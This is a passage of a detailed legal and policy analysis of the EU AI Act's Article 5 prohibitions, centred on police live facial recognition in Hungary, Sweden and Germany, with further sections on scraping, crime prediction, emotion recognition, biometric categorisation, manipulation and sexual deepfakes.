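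A targeted search can be unlawful too. Suppose witnesses describe a man seen before several burglaries, and police use live facial recognition to look for him in one neighbourhood for one weekend. The search has a clear target, place and time, but burglary is not one of the offences listed in Annex II.

The ban applies to a live search for shoplifters only if the police asked for the search. A shop that finds a thief for its own purposes can presumably still call the police, who would then benefit from a live search they could not have ordered themselves.

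Data protection law closes much of this gap. The Dutch regulator warned a supermarket that it could not use live facial recognition against shoplifters without customers' explicit consent or another legal basis. Regulators in France and Spain objected to face scanning at football grounds, and a French court rejected a test of facial recognition in two schools because badges would have been less intrusive.

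### Recorded video and *Glukhin v Russia*

The Act still lets police match faces in recorded video, under looser rules. Under *Article 26*, in the Commission's online edition, police who search recordings for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. These searches are not limited to a list of serious offences. Police also need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. This exempts one of the most obvious uses of the technology, identifying an unknown person in a recording.

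Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, but its rules are part of the high-risk chapter, which has been postponed. Recital 95 adds that retrospective matching should not become a way around the live ban, but recitals are not binding, so it gives little protection in the meantime.

The European Commission gives the example of someone who organises a street protest without notifying the authorities, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. The AI Act would prohibit the police from using live facial recognition in this case, because the offence is neither listed in the Act nor serious enough. But the Act does not prohibit them from comparing recordings from street cameras with photographs from social media.

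Human rights law might restrict police use of facial recognition. The Commission based one of its examples on *Glukhin v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided on 4 July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had held a peaceful one-man protest on the Moscow metro, and the police used facial recognition to identify and find him. The court accepted that detecting crime can be a legitimate aim, but held that both retrospective and live facial recognition were disproportionate because there was no risk to public order or transport safety. It called the technology "highly intrusive" and found that using it was not "necessary in a democratic society".

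The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state, so *Glukhin* limits retrospective matching even where the AI Act does not. The judgment is most useful to peaceful protesters, though they can usually rely on it only after the police have identified them. It gives less guidance on how serious an offence must be before the police may search recordings.

### Borders, sales and exports

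The ban does not cover border control because the Act does not treat checkpoints as publicly accessible. The street leading to a checkpoint normally is publicly accessible, so border police could use live facial recognition at the checkpoint but not on the street. Statewatch criticises the Act for leaving mass biometric surveillance possible in immigration and asylum control. The people affected are often foreigners who cannot vote for the governments that scan them, and they have less choice about being present than visitors to a stadium.

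Companies may sell live face matching systems to European police because the police could not otherwise use the ban's exceptions, for example to search for a kidnapped child. That argument does not justify exports, yet point (h) does not stop a European company from selling such a system to a foreign police force that will use it on demonstrators. Separate export controls may apply.

### Whether the ban permits too much

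Critics argue that the ban is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) concludes that the Act does not effectively ban live identification and still allows it to be used broadly. A thesis published by Stanford Law School, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act regulating the use of facial recognition technologies*, also finds the ban less strict than it seems, partly because its scope is limited.

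Some of this criticism concerns what the ban leaves out, such as recorded video. Another criticism is that the ban legitimizes the uses it lists as exceptions. A government that wants live facial recognition can copy the three exceptions into national law and say that the EU has approved them. The police can then buy cameras for rare emergencies and look for other uses later. In 2021 Biometric Update reported that Xabier Lareo, an official at the EU's data protection supervisor, had warned of such "mission creep".

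The Commission's own examples give some support to this worry. In one of them, police install cameras capable of live matching at places of worship, LGBT+ venues, doctors' offices and pharmacies. The Commission says the Act prohibits indiscriminate identification but not installing the cameras. People who visit these places cannot see whether the matching function is on, so the cameras could discourage them from going even if the police obey the law.

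The main reply to critics of the ban is that Article 5 does not itself authorise any police use, so the full ban applies in a country unless its parliament legislates for exceptions. Before the AI Act, the EU's data protection rules for police already let countries authorise biometric identification where it was strictly necessary, without a fixed list of purposes, so the Act reduced what governments could allow. In its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also sees value in the principle that some uses of AI should be banned, and hopes it will set a global precedent.

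This reply is legally correct but does not fully answer the political point. A list of approved exceptions probably makes it easier for a minister to propose live facial recognition and for police to argue that they need the equipment. How much this matters depends on whether national parliaments and courts take the limits seriously.

### Whether the ban is too narrow

The best evidence that the ban restricts the police too much comes from London. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests there between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter of these arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. The force says it has made over 1,400 arrests in total using the technology, and that more than 1,000 of the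 people arrested were charged or cautioned.

The force later tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same period a year earlier.

Few of these arrests would have been possible under the EU ban. Some suspects were wanted for crimes in Annex II, such as rape and kidnapping, but police in the EU would also have needed a reason to expect each suspect at that place. Officers often don't know where a wanted person is, which is why they want the cameras. While the Act was still a proposal, legal scholar Asress Gikay argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real time use*. The exceptions partly accommodate that view, but they do little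 to help police with ordinary searches for wanted people.

Crime in Croydon may have fallen for reasons other than the cameras, which a comparison with the previous year cannot rule out. Big Brother Watch (2025) disputes that the cameras mainly find serious wanted criminals. The force scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and the group objects that scanning on this scale risks making London feel like "an open prison".

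Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends mainly on whether a scan harms people whom the police never stop. If it doesn't, ten false alerts for 962 arrests looks like a good result. If people change where they go because cameras might identify them, the harm extends to everyone who passes. This seems more plausible at a demonstration or outside a clinic than in a shopping street, but the ban treats all of these places alike. Lawmakers could have protected demonstrations more strictly and let the police search busy streets for people wanted for the most serious crimes. But because someone is always wanted for murder, that rule would also have allowed permanent scanning in city centres.

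## How the facial recognition ban has worked in Hungary, Sweden and Germany

The AI Act lets each national parliament decide whether its police may use live facial recognition within the three exceptions. Sweden has passed a law permitting such use, and both chambers of Germany's parliament approved one in September 2026. In 2025, Hungary instead extended an existing facial recognition system to all petty offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march, without adding the safeguards that Article 5 requires for live use.

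### Hungary's Pride law

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament voted 136 to 27 to ban Pride events and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Euronews (2025) reported that parliament had received the bill only a day earlier and that fines could reach about €500. The law took effect on 15 April.

A new Section 13/A of Hungary's Assembly Act banned any assembly that broke the prohibition in a 2021 "child protection" law on showing children content that depicted or promoted homosexuality or gender change. According to the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny, people committed a petty offence if they took part after police at the scene had told them the event was banned. The state was to spend the fines on child protection.

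Another amendment applied far beyond Pride. Police could previously use facial recognition for a petty offence only if it carried a jail sentence. According to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, they can now use it for any petty offence, including jaywalking, when they don't know who the offender is.

The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the matching system. Its register contains templates made from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records. The register must therefore include most of the adult population, unlike the watchlists that London's police use.

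In the standard procedure, experts at the institute examine the image, and two of them must independently agree on a match. Petty offences follow a faster, automated procedure:

1. The police connect directly to the institute's system and submit a still image, such as a frame from their video of a march.
2. The system converts the face into a template and compares it with the register.
3. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
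4. The police decide which match may be the suspect and request the corresponding photographs from other government databases.

The least serious offences therefore get the least checking. EDRi's description suggests that the system always returns five matches. If so, it would wrongly match a photograph of a foreign visitor who is not in the register to five Hungarians.

### Whether the matching is live

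Article 5 bans only live identification, so the case against Hungary depends mainly on how soon after filming the police match a face. EDRi argues that the automated procedure counts as live. Hungarian police commonly film assemblies, can open petty offence proceedings on the spot, and can be connected to the institute's system during a march, so an officer could identify a marcher within minutes. That would probably not be a significant delay under the Commission's test, since many people stay at a march for hours. The Act also treats identification after a short delay as live to prevent evasion, so analysing still images instead of video would not help the police.

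This argument is partly inference, because EDRi worked out the procedure from Hungarian legislation and filed a freedom of information request to confirm how the police apply it. Article 5 does not prohibit the police from using the same procedure retrospectively, for example by filming a march on Saturday and matching the faces on Monday.

EDRi also argues that the law breaches the ban because it does not rule out live matching. This argument is less convincing on its own, because point (h) forbids using a system, not having the ability to use it. But if Hungary's law does permit live use, it lacks the limits and authorisation rules that Article 5 requires, regardless of how the police have applied it so far.

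Hungary could also argue that fining marchers is not law enforcement, because a petty offence is not a crime. EDRi replies that the EU's Court of Justice considers the nature of the offence and the penalty as well as how national law classifies it, and that these fines are meant to punish. Hungary's data protection law includes petty offences in its definition of law enforcement, though it lists them separately from criminal offences, which helps the government slightly. However, organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and police who scan a march for its organisers also scan everyone else there.

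None of the three exceptions would cover such a search. The offences in Annex II do not include attending or organising a banned march, and the maximum sentence for organising one is well below the required four years.

According to Caroli, an expert cited in heise's *Pride parades*, the practice would violate the AI Act even if Hungary invoked national security or presented the march as a terrorist threat. The Act's exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so it would not apply to a system that also identifies jaywalkers.

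In May 2025, Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, raised a broader objection, that the Pride ban was a purely internal matter outside EU law, according to *Hungary's Pride ban*, a European Parliament briefing (De Groot, 2025). Even if that reasoning holds for the rules on assemblies, it does not hold for facial recognition, which an EU regulation covers directly. The Curia annulled two police bans that spring because the police had not proved that the events were successors to earlier Pride marches. On 20 June it upheld a third and said there was too little time to refer the case to the Court of Justice.

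### What the Commission did

The Commission responded cautiously on facial recognition. According to heise, its spokesman Regnier said that a breach could be assumed if police identified people live, and that data protection law applied in any case. De Groot describes a firmer response, saying the Commission condemned the law as a violation of the AI Act.

The Commission did not follow this up with an infringement procedure, through which it can take a member state to court. In September 2025, the civil liberties groups ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked it to start one and to seek an interim order against the law. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) explains that the groups were worried about Pécs Pride, a march in southern Hungary that police had just banned. On 2 October, two days before the march, the Commission was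 still "studying" the law, according to a campaign document from reclaiming.eu.

The Commission may have delayed because it had no proof of live matching. It could have asked the Hungarian police for their records, as EDRi had urged its AI Office to do. It could also have challenged the wording of the law, which was public from the start.

The marches took place anyway. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the June 2025 march a municipal event, and the organisers estimated that a record 350,000 to 400,000 people came. About 10,000 marched in Pécs, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). The threat of facial recognition did not keep most people away, and may have brought some out in protest. These figures do not measure how many people stayed at home because they feared being identified, the harm lawmakers cited when they adopted the facial recognition ban.

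The police then pursued the organisers, whom they could identify without software. In October they questioned Géza Buzás-Hábel, the organiser of Pécs Pride, as a criminal suspect, and in December they recommended charges against Karácsony. Prosecutors later charged both men.

### After the change of government

In April 2026, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar, whose government took office in May. On 21 April, the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2021 law, in a case the Commission had started years before the Pride ban. According to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will put pro-EU commitments into practice*, the court held that the law violated EU rules on services and data protection, and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression. For the first time, it also found a separate breach of Article 2 of the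 EU Treaty, which sets out the Union's basic values.

The case undermined the legal basis for using facial recognition against Pride, although it did not concern facial recognition itself. Section 13/A bans marches by referring to the 2021 law. If EU law overrides the 2021 law, the police have no valid ground for banning the march, and marchers commit no offence for which the police could identify them. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel because of the judgment.

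The police did not ban Budapest Pride in June 2026, although Section 13/A was still in force. They gave no detailed reasons. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ), suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and allowed the next one because the government had changed. He warned that a later government could use the section again as long as it remained in force (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*).

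On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament removed the restrictions on depicting homosexuality and gender change from the 2021 law. The revised text protects children from content that could seriously harm their development, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). This probably leaves Section 13/A with little effect on Pride, even if parliament has not repealed it.

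The facial recognition rule probably still stands, because it is in the law on petty offences and does not depend on the 2021 law. Meduza mentions no change to it, and reports that human rights advocates were still asking for a review of other Orbán-era provisions.

Repealing the Pride provisions alone would not end the use of facial recognition at protests. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyulekezesi joggal kapcsolatos jogszabaly modositasi javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for reforming assembly law, notes that attending any prohibited assembly was already a petty offence before 2025. Police could therefore use the automated procedure against people at a banned climate or anti-government protest. In July 2026, TASZ (2026) proposed repealing Section 13/A and limiting police use of facial recognition at assemblies. Magyar's party has the two-thirds majority to do both.

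### Sweden's law and the question of prosecutors

A dedicated law has allowed Swedish police to use live facial recognition since 1 July 2026. The table compares that law, as summarized in the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, with the AI Act's limits.

| | AI Act | Swedish law |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation | Kidnapping, human trafficking or "human exploitation" |
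| Missing people | Any missing person | Those whom police suspect to be victims of crime |
| Threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack | Imminent risk that the person sought will commit a serious crime endangering others |
| Suspects and convicted people | Offence listed in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Serious crime with a possible sentence of at least four years |
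| Who authorises | Court or independent authority | Prosecutor or court |
| Emergencies | Request within 24 hours | Request within 24 hours |

Sweden's law is stricter than the Act in some respects. For example, police could not use it to look for a missing adult who had left a suicide note unless they also suspected a crime. They also seem to need an imminent danger before they can search for a potential terrorist who has not yet committed an offence, whereas a foreseeable attack is enough under the Act.

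The Swedish rule on suspects may be broader than the Act allows. The Act requires both a listed offence and a possible sentence of four years, but the Riksdag mentions only the sentence. If that were the only condition, police could use facial recognition to look for someone suspected of aggravated theft, which can carry more than four years in Sweden but is not in Annex II. The Act would still prohibit that search, since an EU regulation takes precedence over national law. The two laws would not conflict if "serious crime" in the Swedish law covers only the listed offences.

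The Swedish law also covers attempts, preparation and conspiracy where these carry a long enough sentence. Annex II of the Act doesn't say whether preparing a listed offence counts, though including preparation makes sense for a planned murder. The Swedish law's term "human exploitation" could also include forced labour, which the Act's exception for victims covers only if it amounts to trafficking.

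A more serious problem is who can issue the permits. A Swedish court clearly qualifies under the Act, but a prosecutor may fail the Commission's test of independence, because prosecutors in Sweden often lead the investigation of serious crimes. If a prosecutor leading a murder inquiry could also issue the permit to scan a railway station for the suspect, nobody outside the investigation would have checked whether the search was necessary.

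Sweden could reply that prosecutors have a legal duty to be objective and can decide faster than a court. Speed is a weak reason, because the emergency rule already lets police start without a permit. The Commission might accept a second prosecutor with no role in the case, though a defendant could object that both belonged to the office bringing the charges. The safest solution would be to send every request to a court, which would not require a change in the law because Swedish courts can already issue permits.

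### Germany's federal police law

Germany's live facial recognition power is part of a wider reform of the law governing its 55,000 federal police officers, whose duties include guarding railway stations and borders. The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, added the power late. *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026) reported in early July that they had proposed an amendment to let the force match live images from surveillance cameras.

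The Bundestag, Germany's lower house, approved the bill within days, but the vote was not final. The bill needed an absolute majority of all members, or at least 316 votes. Some lawmakers had already left, and the Bundestag held a standing vote without an exact count. The investigative outlet Correctiv said a video showed fewer than 316 members in the chamber, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

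The Bundestag therefore voted again on 25 September 2026, this time by roll call and without a debate, as Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) had announced. ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reported that the bill reached the required majority. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, consented the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). A German federal law takes effect only after the president signs it and the government publishes it.

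The law allows live facial recognition where there is an urgent danger to the state or to an individual, Biometric Update reports. Danger to an individual is close to the Act's exception for threats to life and physical safety. Danger to the state is harder to fit into the Act, which has no exception for it as such. A planned bombing of a government building would qualify as a terrorist threat, but a plot to steal state secrets would not. The German government might invoke the national security exemption for such a plot, but that exemption would not cover cameras that the police also use to fight ordinary crime.

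On this description, the German law is narrower than Sweden's in one important way, because it covers present dangers but not searches for people wanted for past crimes. Green politicians still questioned whether live facial recognition was legal, and the Left party warned that the law would make excessive surveillance normal. taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) also lists checks without specific grounds among the new powers.

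Some of the other powers fall outside the ban on live identification. Software that detects threatening behaviour on video, for example, doesn't have to identify anyone. The Bundesrat is also proposing a change to criminal procedure that would let police compare faces with publicly accessible online images. Such searches would usually be retrospective and so would not breach point (h), but the separate ban on scraping faces from the internet could limit how police build a database for them.

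Sweden and Germany offer some evidence on both sides of the argument over whether the exceptions legitimise live facial recognition. Their parliaments passed specific laws that stay fairly close to the Act's limits, and Sweden's requires a permit for each search. But both countries gave their police an explicit power to scan crowds after the EU had supposedly banned the practice. Without the Act, they might have adopted broader powers, or none.

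### Enforcing Article 5

The authority that investigates a suspected breach varies by country and often by sector, as in Ireland's draft law. For biometric systems used by police, the Act requires the regulator to be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. This independence matters in cases like Hungary's, where an agency under the interior ministry would have had to investigate the ministry's own police.

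Even an independent regulator may be unable to fine a police force, because each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The regulator can still investigate, and data protection law gives it further powers over how police handle biometric data, but it cannot repeal a law that parliament has passed.

People whom the police identify can go to a national court. The AI Act applies directly, so someone facing a fine could argue that police had matched their face illegally. The Act does not require courts to exclude such evidence, so the outcome may depend on national procedure. A court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 5, but the Curia's decisions on Pride show that judges may refuse to refer a case or say they have no time to do so.

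The Commission can challenge the law itself through an infringement procedure. It first sends the government a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, and it can take the case to the Court of Justice if the government does not comply. The procedure is slow. The Commission began its case against Hungary's 2021 law in July 2021 and referred it to the court a year later, and the judgment came in April 2026. By then, Hungarian authorities had used the law to ban two Pride marches. An interim order could have suspended the facial recognition rules much sooner, which is why ECNL asked for one.

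People can also challenge police facial recognition at the European Court of Human Rights. Because *Glukhin v Russia* covers both live and retrospective matching, applicants do not have to prove when the police matched their faces. Buzás-Hábel and four organisations took his case to the court in January 2026, ILGA-Europe reports. However, the court cannot enforce the AI Act, and applicants usually have to exhaust the remedies in their own country first.

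By early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have imposed a fine under Article 5, and the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the article. The Danish inspections completed in September are among the few known enforcement steps. The Commission is also not known to have brought an infringement case over the ban on live facial recognition.

This short record does not prove that the bans are ineffective. Authorities have had full market surveillance powers only since August 2026, and companies may have dropped prohibited products without announcing it. Hungary is less reassuring, because its law was public, the Commission knew about it, and civil society groups had set out the legal case in detail. An election and a judgment on an older law made the Pride march lawful again, but the rule allowing police to identify protesters by their faces apparently remained in force.

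## The EU's other prohibited practices

Hungary's police match faces against photographs from identity cards and other official records. A company can build a similar database from pictures that people post online, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans the usual method, which is untargeted scraping with AI. The article also bans some forms of crime prediction, emotion recognition, biometric sorting and manipulation, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Most of these bans are narrower than their short descriptions suggest, because each has conditions that exclude similar practices.

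### Scraping faces from the internet

Point (e) bans AI tools that build or enlarge a facial recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of people's pictures from the internet or CCTV. Scraping means collecting material automatically with software. It is untargeted when the software, which the European Commission compares to a vacuum cleaner, gathers whatever faces it finds instead of looking for particular people. Posting a photograph on social media does not count as consent to this. A company also cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has collected everyone's pictures.

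The best-known database of this kind belongs to Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches mainly to police. Its software collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites, along with the addresses of the pages where they appeared. It converted each face into a template, so an officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get matching photographs with links that might reveal the person's name. The Guidelines describe the same method in their example of prohibited scraping, though they do not mention Clearview.

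European regulators had already acted against Clearview under the GDPR. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputed that the GDPR applied to it. By late 2025, it was not known to have paid any of these fines, which total €95.7 million.

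The AI Act's higher maximum fine does not make fines easier to collect from a company outside the EU. The ban may also be harder to apply to Clearview than the GDPR, which covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Whether the AI Act applies depends on where a provider sells a system or where people use its output, so point (e) would probably not apply if Clearview scraped Europeans' photographs but sold searches only to American police.

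If Clearview sold its service to a European police force while still adding scraped faces to its database, the company would probably breach the ban. It is less clear whether the police would, because they would search the database without expanding it. The ban does not cover databases built before February 2025 unless their owners expand them by AI scraping, although data protection law still applies.

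Police may use a scraper that looks only for pictures of one wanted criminal, because that search is targeted. The ban also doesn't cover collecting faces to train an image generator that depicts fictitious people. The Commission's treatment of face search engines is less convincing. It considers a search targeted if the system receives one person's photograph and looks for the same face online. But a search engine can usually return results quickly only if it has already collected and indexed many other people's faces, which is what Clearview did.

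### Predicting crime from a profile

Point (d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate is "based solely on" profiling or on the person's character traits and other characteristics. Recital 42 explains that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Its examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car.

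A police system that predicted terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status would breach the ban. The European Commission would probably also prohibit a system that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high risk score.

Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover systems that also rely on other evidence. The Commission says this evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so police could not escape the ban by adding one trivial fact. The Act also expressly exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if detectives know that two men have discussed buying weapons on the dark web, they may use AI to analyse the movements of the men's cars and assess the risk of an armed robbery. The detectives had grounds for suspicion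 before they used the system, whereas in the terrorism example the suspicion came from the system.

The Commission gives another example that is harder to defend, in which a judge deciding on pretrial detention may use a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. The judge must still find valid grounds for detention. But the tool's prediction is based more on people who resemble the defendant than on what the defendant did, so it could influence the judge in much the way the ban is meant to prevent.

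Place-based prediction normally falls outside the ban because it does not assess an individual. Police may use AI to rate streets by their risk of burglary and send more patrols to those with high scores. The system becomes person-based if it then uses a street's score to rate someone who lives there.

Place-based prediction can still affect residents whom nobody has scored. Extra patrols may lead police to stop more people and record more minor offences, which could raise the area's score again. The Commission acknowledges that predicting crime from historical data can reinforce bias, but point (d) does not address this effect on whole neighbourhoods.

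The ban also excludes predictions about companies and about administrative offences, which matters for tax and welfare agencies. The Commission would normally prohibit a tax authority from predicting criminal tax offences from dual nationality, birthplace and number of children. An authority that looks only for irregularities is outside point (d), even if its checks later produce evidence of a crime. The Dutch childcare benefit model would therefore probably not have breached this ban, despite its nationality indicator, because it was used to find errors in applications. However, as with Hungary's petty offences, classifying an offence as administrative in national law does not settle whether the ban applies.

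### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Point (f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm, so it does not cover software that infers a writer's mood from the words of an email. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an employer does not need an exception to use a device that warns tired lorry drivers.

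Recital 44 gives two main reasons for the ban. The science is doubtful, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within the same person. Employees and students also have less power than those who monitor them. The table shows how the Commission applies the ban.

| Use | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employer infers applicants' emotions during recruitment | Prohibited | Recruitment counts as part of the workplace |
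| A supermarket tracks whether its staff are happy | Prohibited | The staff are at work |
| A university infers students' interest and attention from their emotions | Prohibited | The students are in education |
| A university tracks eye movements to detect cheating in an online exam | Allowed | The system does not infer emotions |
| A school uses emotion recognition in role-play to train actors | Allowed | The results cannot affect grades or certificates |
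| A bank looks for customers who seem about to commit a robbery | Not covered | The system does not track employees |

The medical exception allows, for example, a system that assists an autistic employee or student. Devices used for therapy must be certified as medical devices. An employer may not use the exception to detect burnout or depression among staff or monitor general stress levels.

The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not to property. An employer could measure the stress of workers who handle dangerous chemicals if high stress would create a specific danger. The employer could not use the data to assess their performance and would have to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. If courts accept this narrow interpretation, employers will have little room to present ordinary monitoring as a safety measure.

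The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions does not cover police who use the technology on a suspect or a crowd, because these people are not the police's employees or students. A police force may not use it to monitor its own officers' emotions, but it may use an AI lie detector in an interrogation if other laws allow it. The Act classifies such tools as high-risk, so the main duties concerning them will not apply until December 2027.

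The reasons for banning emotion recognition apply at least as strongly to its use by police and migration authorities. The technology is no more scientifically sound in an interrogation room, and an asylum seeker usually has less freedom to refuse it than an employee. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi and eight other organisations, criticises the Act for still allowing emotion recognition in policing and migration.

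The European Commission considered similar requests, particularly about migration, in its 2026 review of the bans. It saw no immediate need for a change because it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but it flagged the issue for further consideration. Those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have gathered such evidence.

### Sorting people by race, religion or sexuality

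Point (g) bans systems that use biometric data to work out an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership. Unlike the bans on social scoring and manipulation, it doesn't require bad treatment or harm. A shop that used cameras to guess each visitor's religion would breach it even if the shop treated everyone the same. The list leaves out sex, age and disability, so point (g) would not stop the shop from estimating visitors' ages.

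The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may, for example, label photographs by race to check whether its facial recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The developer is organising a dataset rather than drawing conclusions about people in front of a camera. Without this exception, the ban could make discrimination harder to detect.

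The exception is less clear for police. Its last words exempt "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", without repeating that the police must have acquired the data lawfully. On a broad reading, police could sort people by race or religion without breaching point (g). The European Commission reads the exception more narrowly, as covering lawfully acquired datasets, including those used by police.

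The narrow reading is more plausible, because a broader one would exempt the authorities that could do the most harm with such systems. Even under the narrow reading, it is unclear whether police who lawfully film a demonstration could then label the marchers by race. Data protection law for police forbids discriminatory profiling and may protect those marchers more than the AI Act does.

### Manipulation and exploitation

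Points (a) and (b) concern AI that changes what people do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, an annotated online edition of Article 5, point (a) has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
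3. The distortion causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, if the systems' aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require deception, so a lender could breach it by using AI to find people in desperate debt and push them into ruinous loans, even if every advertisement was accurate.

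Using AI to imitate a relative's voice and defraud someone of their savings probably breaches point (a). In its 2026 review, the European Commission said that systems intended for scams may fall under either point, but only if the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the AI system. A shop's chatbot that falsely claims a €10 phone case is about to sell out may also be deceptive, but the likely loss is too small for the ban to apply, though consumer law still can.

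The text sets no threshold for significant harm. Losing €500 may be a nuisance to one person and leave another unable to pay rent. Small losses to many people are also difficult to judge. Point (a) covers harm to a "group of persons", so a deceptive scheme that took €20 from each of 100,000 people could qualify because the group lost €2 million. Point (b) covers only harm to "that person or another person", which makes it harder to argue that small losses should be added together when a company exploits vulnerable people without deceiving them.

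The threshold keeps ordinary advertising and persuasion out of the ban, but it also makes the ban hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly. The Commission believes the worst mental health chatbots, AI companions and addictive designs may already be covered, and it plans to monitor them. To prove that a companion chatbot breaches the ban, a regulator might have to separate the chatbot's influence over many months from everything else that affected the user's decisions.

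### Sexual images and child abuse material

For its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and flagged sexual deepfakes as a practice that Article 5 did not cover. Points (a) and (b) do not apply to someone who uses AI to make a nude image of a colleague, because the system does not manipulate the colleague into doing anything.

The political pressure came from a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes global outrage over nude images Grok produced of people without their consent. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission, the Irish data protection regulator and two British regulators opened formal investigations related to such images.

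The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council and the European Parliament both added one in their negotiating positions of March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its approval of the deal, the lawmaker Michael McNamara said nudification apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women".

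Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, regardless of consent, but national law may allow activities such as police investigations.

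The two bans set different conditions for those who supply a system and those who use it. Under the text of the European Parliament and Council, a provider breaches them in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

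A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image does not count.

An app sold to undress people in photographs without their consent falls under the first case, whatever filters it has. A general image generator falls under the second case if it does the same on request and lacks adequate safeguards. As safeguards, its provider could remove abusive images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, and let people report misuse.

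These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts at evasion and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. If someone retrained a model to remove its safeguards, the original provider would probably not be liable, because retraining is a significant technical modification.

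Several uses remain lawful under point (ba). An artist may generate a nude of a fictitious adult, and a clothes shop may offer a virtual fitting tool that does not expose intimate parts. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph is also allowed because it does not make the image more revealing.

The rule for deployers probably does not cover a teenager who privately makes a nude image of a classmate, because a private individual is not a deployer. Criminal law may apply instead. The AI Act contributes mainly by making the company that supplied the app responsible, which could prevent many images at once.

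### Whether the new bans were rushed

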